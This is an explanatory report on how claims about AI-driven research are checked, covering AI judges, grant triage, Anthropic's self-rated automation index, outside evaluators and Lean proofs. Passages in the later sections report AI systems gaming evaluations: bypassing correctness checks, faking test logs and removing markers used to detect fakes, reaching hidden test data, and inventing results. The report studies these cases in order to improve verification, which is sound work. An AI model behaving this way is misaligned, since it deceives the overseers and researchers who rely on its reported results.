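It is also unclear which judge was more accurate. Each was very consistent with itself, but the two gave the same answer on only 81% of the integrity items. Since most items pass, they would have agreed on about 70% by chance. Claude may have missed real faults, or GPT may have reported faults that were not there. Scientists have not settled the 438 questions on which the judges disagreed. Until they do, the number of papers counted as passing depends partly on which judge is used.

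### Judging the paper or the files

Many AI judges never see the files. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It introduces ResearchArena, a simple set-up in which three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, chose their own ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers in total.

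An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave the Claude agent's papers the highest scores, about the same as the average human submission to the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The scores fell sharply when AI agents reviewed the papers together with the files. Human auditors then found invented results, experiments too small to support their conclusions, and experiments that did not follow the plan.

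The GPT agent's paper contradicted the files in 5% of cases, compared with 77% for the Kimi agent. The rates of invented references were 8% and 72%, respectively. Either fault can go unnoticed in a well-written paper.

The second reviewer may have been stricter than the first, so access to the files may not explain the whole fall in scores. The result also doesn't show that the human papers were sounder, because the comparison with ICLR relied on the text alone, and some human papers might also have lost marks if reviewers had inspected their authors' files. But the human audit found faults in the agents' work that a reader of the papers could easily miss, so the first reviewer's high scores were poor evidence that the experiments were sound.

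Some recent research systems still rely on such reviews at the final stage. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes agents that planned and ran physics experiments. Their final reviewers started new conversations and received only the manuscript, without the code, the raw data or the agents' earlier discussions. This kept earlier arguments from swaying the reviewers, but a reviewer without the data cannot tell whether a number came from the right measurement.

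After the reviews, the lead agent decided that the experimental evidence was sufficient and had another agent add the information the reviewers had asked for. This may have been the right decision. Other agents had already checked the calculations and the feasibility of the experiment, so the final review was not the only safeguard, but it was a weak test of the measurements.

### A funding call that AI helped to decide

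Research funders have a strong reason to use AI judges, because applications are increasing and human reviewers are scarce. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders, which on average received 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022.

In June 2026 CRANE (2026), a publicly funded network for cyber security research in the UK, invited applications for about £580,000 in grants. Applicants could use AI tools. The call also allowed for AI tools in the initial assessment, but it made reviewers accountable for their reviews and left a panel to decide the final ranking and identify applications that were not good enough to fund.

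In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any person saw them. The panel could rank the rest, but it could not correct any mistakes the AI made in rejecting the others. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder that funds CRANE, was planning a more cautious approach for its own grants. It intended to start with a trial on past applications, comparing the AI's conclusions with people's decisions.

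The Spanish foundation La Caixa also uses AI to reject applications, but two people check each rejection. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the foundation's system flagged 122 of 714 applications in one round as unlikely to succeed, and the reviewers reinstated 46 of them.

Rejecting the 46 rescued applications would probably have denied funding to only a few projects. La Caixa sent 638 applications to expert reviewers and funded 34, about 5%. If the rescued applications were as good as the rest, two or three would have received grants, and probably fewer if the AI's doubts had any basis. But the reviewers knew that the AI had flagged these applications, which may have made them less willing to rescue others. At CRANE, where the AI rejected half of the applications instead of a sixth, the risk of losing good ones was presumably greater.

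AI assessment raises concerns beyond accuracy. ERR News' *Prorector* reported several objections from Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, when the Estonian Research Council announced plans to test it. Human experts must declare conflicts of interest and can lose their reputation if they act improperly. Moora argued that if an AI assessment influences a decision, applicants may find it harder to establish what went wrong and challenge the outcome. They may also start writing for the algorithm instead of explaining their ideas as well as they can.

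In October, after criticism from academics, CRANE agreed to review all applications again, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported. The criticism does not show that the AI chose badly, but the second review could provide better evidence if the new reviewers do not know which applications the AI rejected. If they want to fund several of those, the AI's filter was too crude. If they want to fund none, the filter may have worked well, or the AI and the reviewers may have preferred the same well-written proposals. To find out which, someone would have to fund a few of the rejected projects and see how they turn out.

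## How far do AI companies' own figures rest on self-assessment?

AI companies also use AI judges to measure how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used for this estimate.

### The R&D Automation Index

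Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with no AI or less than full collaboration | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Roughly 64% or more |
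| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

The ratings draw on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. A level describes who did the work, not how good it was, so a pointless experiment that Claude ran almost alone could still count as AI-led.

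According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company believes other laboratories could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Until people outside the company have checked a sample of the ratings, the 26% is best read as Claude's estimate of its own role.

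AI companies still have good reasons to publish figures based on self-assessment. Only insiders can see the work, and people would need a very long time to rate so many records by hand. Even if a rater gets the level wrong, it can still show the trend, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight.

### A real trend or a different rater

The comparison with the bathroom scale works only if the rater's errors stay the same. The share that a rater reports is

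r = hs + f(1 − s)

where s is the true share of AI-led work, h is the probability that the rater recognises such work, and f is the probability that it wrongly labels other work as AI-led. In February r was below 1%. Unless Claude already led much of the work, f must also have been no more than about 1%. If it was still that low in August, false labels could account for only about one of the 26 points.

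The rater might instead confuse work Claude led with work it collaborated on. Suppose that in August Claude actually led 5% of the work and collaborated on another 85%. A rater that mistook a quarter of the collaborative work for AI-led work would report 26%. But the same rater would have reported less than 1% in February only if Claude had collaborated on less than 4% of the work. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude were already delegating code and bug-hunting to it in January, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). A constant tendency to confuse the two therefore cannot explain the rise.

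A change of rater could raise the ratings even if the AI's contribution stayed the same. If Anthropic rated each month with its newest model at the time, later models might apply the scale more generously. The records could also change, for example if agents began writing the progress notes and described their own part more fully than a busy engineer would have.

To separate these causes, evaluators could have both raters score both sets of records. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

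| | February records | August records |
|---|---|---|
| February's rater | 1% | 15% |
| August's rater | 10% | 26% |

Comparing 1% with 26% would suggest a rise of 25 points, but with either rater alone the rise is only 14 or 16 points. The rest comes from changing the rater. This test would miss a fault the raters share, so people should also rate a random sample without knowing which month each item came from. Using a model from another company as a rater would help less, since different models often make the same mistakes.

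The share of work that AI leads also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a company completes 100 pieces of work a month, none led by AI, and agents then add 35 small ones that nobody would have done otherwise. AI now leads 35 of 135 pieces, or 26%, although people do as much work as before. Counting hours would give a very different result. In August, agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in the research organisations, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

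### Other figures that rely on Claude's judgement

Claude also rates itself in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how AI is speeding up the company's work. A Claude judge read records of coding sessions and counted a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

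A lack of corrections is a reasonable sign of success if users check the work, but they may not have time. Infobae reports that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need more than half a working day each week to read everything their agents produce. The success rate could therefore rise partly because people have stopped checking.

Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

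Anthropic notes that this was not a fair comparison of models and people, because it deliberately picked moments when the human choice could have been better. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative. But with 129 moments, the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a Claude judge might give higher ratings to suggestions that resemble its own.

Some of the company's other figures don't rely on such a judge. Before each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the faster program must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Because the speedup is timed and the checks are fixed, this result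 is much stronger evidence of improvement than the session ratings, but only for one narrow kind of task.

A single success story can combine measurement and personal estimate. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The company could measure that reduction by counting errors, but the claim that a person would have needed four years to do the work is an estimate by the engineer who supervised Claude.

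Anthropic's monitoring figures don't show how much misbehavior went undetected. An automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. The rate could be that low because the agents rarely misbehaved or because the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. To find out how much the monitors miss, evaluators would have to plant harmful actions and count how many get through.

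OpenAI has proposed a measure of progress that avoids AI judges altogether. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* makes the case for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8.

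Anyone with the model and the text can repeat a perplexity calculation, but if a company keeps both private, readers still have to take its word for the result. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity also measures the model itself, not how much of the research the model did.

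### Asking employees

People also have trouble judging how much AI contributes. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a company survey the next month, only 27% of employees said Claude had made them more productive, according to Infobae. The two results may be compatible, since the second survey was not limited to research teams. But they show how much the results can depend on who answers and what the question is.

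The best-known reason for distrusting such estimates is a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly decided which programming tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the developers thought AI had reduced the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 20%.

The trial used models from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, and some of the developers had little experience with AI tools, so it is poor evidence of how much AI helps now. It still gives good reason to think that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

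Kwa reports that METR has since been unable to run a new randomised trial because developers wanted so much to use AI. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI roughly doubled their output. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that it helps them, but it could also mean that they enjoy using it. If those who benefit most refuse to take part in a trial, the trial will understate how useful AI is.

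### A survey about risk

Employees' opinions matter more when a company uses them to decide whether a model is safe. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most relevant tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

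In May, METR published a critical review of this argument. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would all have chosen that answer, and a reader could have taken their agreement as reassurance.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also criticised the wording of the survey. The survey opened with a statement that employees' answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the label above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards lower estimates.

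Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds, so nobody believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with people who had given reassuring answers, though some of them might also have misunderstood. METR, which had read only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

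METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mainly on outside evidence, namely its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The company's conclusion can therefore be sound even though its own evidence was inadequate.

A company's interests can also push its figures up or down. In the February report, low estimates of the model's ability helped to show that it was safe. The automation index came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for slower AI development. A high figure could support both causes. None of this shows that anyone distorted the numbers, but readers should consider which result would have suited the company.

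### From lines of code to research output

Counting output avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa tried to work out what the increase meant for researchers' total output.

Kwa's simplest model treats research output Y as a combination of code, C, and everything else, E, such as thinking and writing:

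Y = C^β × E^(1 − β)

If code output rises by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If that share was half and M = 8, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This result depends heavily on the guess about time, since it would be 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with a share of 70%.

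By contrast, Kwa's estimate depends little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to other tasks, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough.

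Kwa also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Both assumptions are doubtful. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, lowers the estimate to about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write programs they barely need because writing them has become easy and fun. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note objected that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

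Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, assuming AI helps only with code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

The estimate is also less stable now. In an October securities filing, described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's simplest model, this gives a factor of 6.7. The substitution question mattered little before only because M was close to 7.4. With M = 45, the same range of assumptions gives anything from 3.7 to 12. Research output per person may have more than doubled in a quarter, but it is at least as plausible that lines of code have become a worse measure of it.

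Between December 2025 and May 2026, code submissions per engineer at Anthropic rose about 5.1-fold, while deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold, according to Financial Express. An agent cannot mass-produce deals or hires, because each needs another person's agreement, though both also depend on how fast the company is growing. Anthropic's researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters' code output rose sharply. The engineers were not randomly assigned, so some may have adopted agents because they had a lot of code to write.

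### Outside evaluators

Evaluators with access to a company's data can check more than its published figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers interviewed staff and studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

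METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result. Kwa's earlier estimate is also compatible with the result, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour. By one rule of thumb Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output would speed up overall progress about 1.8-fold.

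The assessment, which depends partly on AI judges, supports the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but does not confirm the 26% figure. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

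Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies do give it access to their models and free usage (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

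Redactions on this scale are avoidable. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where marked in the text, the redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Two companies have since given outside evaluators a more permanent role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators, each working within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI keep different powers over what the evaluators publish.

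| Evaluation | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| METR's May review of Anthropic's risk report | Redact sensitive information or veto publication (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information, though METR can disclose that it did so and whether findings depended on it |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Require narrow redactions, but not veto reports |
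| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In September, the company announced plans for embedded evaluators and said they would monitor measures such as the automation index. With access to the work records, these evaluators could rate a sample themselves and have a new rater score old records again.

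More companies are due to have outside auditors soon. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist.

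## How can a working system be told from a plausible description?

The best evidence for outside auditors comes from outside the system or company under review. The table lists seven checks, ordered roughly from least to most dependent on the author's word.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms. | Whether the statement means what people think it means, and whether it matters |
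| Hidden test | The system does well on these cases. | Other kinds of cases, and why the system works |
| Physical experiment | The instruments gave this reading. | Whether the reading means what the report says it means |
| Re-running from a clean copy | The code produces the reported result. | Whether the code does what the report describes, and whether the test was fair |
| Replication by others | The result does not depend on one team's code or luck. | Mistakes in the shared plan |
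| Expert review | The reviewers found no fatal fault in what they read. | Faults in what they did not read, and what other reviewers would have said |
| An AI's opinion | A model found the work convincing. | Almost everything else, unless the model has a good record on similar work |

Ding and colleagues similarly rank ways of checking a claim by whether a claim that passes must be true, and by how hard it would be for a system to pass if the claim were false. They rank an automatic test above a human expert because a well-written paper can mislead a person.

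The order is approximate, since a careful replication can be worth more than a hidden test with 20 questions. One project may also need several checks. When an agent directs a telescope, the next observation can show whether it chose a good target, but this does not test the agent's explanation of what the telescope recorded. Ding and colleagues warn that readers may trust the explanation just because the choice of target passed a strong check.

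### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier steps or from axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Using the kernel to check a language model's work isn't circular because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the model relies on statistics while the kernel applies fixed rules of logic.

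On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

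1. The formal statement is correct. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
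4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

A dishonest or careless author could get Lean's kernel to accept a theorem without proof by declaring it an axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by listing the axioms that the main theorems depend on. They are the three that Lean proofs normally use. Sutherland also published the exported proof and instructions for repeating the checks, the fastest of which takes less than four minutes on a large computer.

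A bug in a proof checker's kernel could let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses, including in Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. A mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all the others, particularly when they were written separately in different programming languages.

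Claude helped find the proof, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under close human supervision, Claude also wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche is consistent. Lean's official kernel accepted both the proof of the hypothesis and the proof about con-leche, so the evidence does not depend only on a checker that Claude wrote. A checker called nanoda, written independently in another language, also accepted the proof of the hypothesis. Anyone can run these programs on the published file without using Claude.

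### Proving the right theorem

A kernel cannot tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In words, Lean's version of the Riemann hypothesis is:

For every complex number s other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians have long known that the zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers, so the hypothesis excludes them. The function has no ordinary value at 1, but in Lean it must have some value for every input, so the statement excludes 1 as well.

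If someone mistakenly limited the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to numbers with a real part greater than 1, it would be true, easy to prove and useless, because the zeta function has no zeros there. Lean would still accept the proof. A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, that means reading a short statement and some well-known definitions instead of 17 million lines of proof. A theorem about less familiar objects may depend on many new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

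Even a correct formal proof may not support the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

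An announcement can also claim more than the theorem proves. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. Such a proof would be part of solving another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the author also proves further properties of the theory. Rerunning the kernel could not settle this disagreement, which is about what the prize problem requires.

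### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, for example by repairing proofs and correcting claims.

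All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that the papers with code are better. The three shared a single error, and a randomly placed error would have had about a 55% chance of falling in a paper without code. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel checks each step and would have rejected one with the wrong sign.

That reason applies fully only after someone has also done the other checks. Xena says that AI-generated Lean code needs tests before a reader can rely on it, and that as of mid-November nobody had done them systematically for OpenAI's release. The manuscripts with code were therefore more trustworthy than the rest, but they had not yet received the same scrutiny as the Riemann proof.

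Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Correct results may still be uninteresting, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether its result is interesting. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant.

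### Search with an automatic evaluator

Most problems have no formal proof to check, but some have answers that a program can score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to search for better programs:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a separate program that scores each version.
2. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some earlier versions with their scores, and the model proposes changes to the code.
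3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions and uses them in later requests to the model, then repeats the process.

One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and applying a well-known shortcut from 1969 takes 49. Anyone can work through the algebra to confirm that the new method gives the right product, whether or not the model understood why it works or could have predicted that it would.

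This makes AlphaEvolve's results much stronger evidence than a proposal for a faster method. But they are evidence about the whole system, including the person who chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoveryAgent* that most scientific tasks have no such evaluator. Where one exists, a search that tries thousands of programs will tend to exploit any mistakes in it.

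### How tests fail

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites programs for graphics processors to make them run faster. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that some of the fastest programs did not work properly. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation handled memory, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

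This kind of flaw can produce impressive numbers. Suppose an evaluator first runs the original program and leaves its answer in memory. A new program could then return that answer almost instantly without calculating anything, and the evaluator would record it as correct and extremely fast.

A false record can do similar damage. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 system, rewrites the code of a coding agent and keeps versions according to their benchmark scores. In one case, an agent that had never run its tests produced a log showing that they had passed, then treated the log as real. When the researchers added a score to discourage false logs, one version removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect them.

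Evaluators can guard against both problems by running the tests themselves, on a machine the agent cannot change, and keeping their own record. To check the tests themselves, Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing "less than" to "greater than", and seeing whether a test fails. This is especially useful when the same agent wrote the code and the tests. If the tests catch 45 of 50 deliberate faults, someone should look at the other five. Some may leave the output correct, but others may reveal a gap in the tests.

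Hidden tests are harder to exploit because a system cannot tailor its work to questions it has not seen. Queen and colleagues tested their research agent on classifying stars whose brightness varies. On stars withheld from the agent, its program averaged 86.2% accuracy across the types of star, compared with 83.6% for a program based on measurements chosen by experts. That 2.6-point lead was statistically significant, but a 1.1-point lead over a rival AI system was not.

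A test stays hidden only if the agent cannot access it. Queen and colleagues discovered that an agent developing a model had gained access to test data. Because they had saved every stage of the project, they could find where this happened, return to an earlier stage, block the access and repeat the research. Without those records, they might have missed the leak or had to discard the whole project.

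### What an experiment measures

A physical experiment gives a result that an agent cannot change by describing it differently. Ding and colleagues describe automated laboratories that make thin films, measure how well each one conducts electricity and use the result to choose the next recipe. If a model predicts that a film will conduct well and the film doesn't, the laboratory tries another recipe.

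The evidence is weaker when someone has to interpret the measurement. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. It had certainly made something, but later scrutiny raised doubts about whether it had identified the compounds correctly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that people still need to check how such systems identify materials and whether the materials are new.

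An experiment may also confirm a result without confirming the explanation. If an AI system proposes that a drug will kill cancer cells by blocking a certain protein, and the cells die, the drug may have killed them in some other way. To test the explanation, scientists could remove the protein and see whether the drug still works.

### Re-running and replicating the work

Many reports can be wrong because the files have changed. In an example from Barnes, the second step of a project creates data that the eighth step uses. An agent later changes the second step without telling anyone, so the final result no longer matches the current code. Rerunning everything from a clean copy, on a machine with none of the old files, would reveal the mismatch.

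Code can run without errors and still not use the method described in the report, so Shen and colleagues combine reading the code with running it. Their auditing system may fix small problems, such as an incorrect file path, but it may not change the method. Otherwise, it might make a broken project work and then credit the original author with the result.

Missing material often prevents such checks, as it did for nearly half of the AutoSOTA projects. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% with random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) or execution traces.

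The other results may still be true, but a reader who runs the code and gets a different number cannot tell whether the original was a mistake, a lucky run or an invention. Only 38% of the systems came with any account of how the developers had checked that the results were new. That figure is less certain, because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

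Barnes proposes a six-level scale for such records. The lowest level requires results that a person has verified and stored with a history of changes. The highest requires a public archive that includes the conversations with the AI, a second agent's independent reconstruction of the analysis, and signed statements from outside researchers who have regenerated the results. Barnes stresses that the scale does not measure accuracy, since a project could reach the top level and still use an unsuitable method.

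In a replication, another team follows the description but writes its own program or collects its own data, so it is less likely to repeat an accidental error than if it reran the original code. The team may still repeat a mistake in the plan, such as an unfair comparison. A failed replication is hard to interpret because either team could have made a mistake, or the description may have left out an important detail.

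### How much peer review shows

Expert reviewers can notice an unfair comparison or an unimportant question, which no automatic test will do. But conference reviewers usually have only a few hours for each paper. Kirgis and colleagues note that the NeurIPS conference asks reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then only the first committee accepted about 12 of those, which is about half of its 25 acceptances.

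The committees still did better than chance. If each had picked 25 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 37. A single acceptance is therefore some evidence that a paper is good, but not much, and it is even weaker evidence about the system that wrote it.

Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The reviewers did not know which papers were written by AI. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops generally accept a larger share of papers than main conferences do. If a mediocre paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one of three would be accepted 66% of the time.

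The developers disclosed all three submissions, so readers can see that one in three was accepted. A complete count would also include any papers they discarded before choosing those three. Kirgis and colleagues warn that developers can generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the acceptances. A paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, was accepted at the main ACL conference on language research, which is harder to get into, but people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers. The acceptance is therefore evidence of what people and AI can do together.

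### When a chatbot says it is a discovery

An AI's opinion ranks last as evidence because an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the text. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which is based on four attempts at automated research, advises people to work from the raw data instead of a model's interpretation. Models tended to mistake errors for meaningful results and to be too optimistic about mediocre results.

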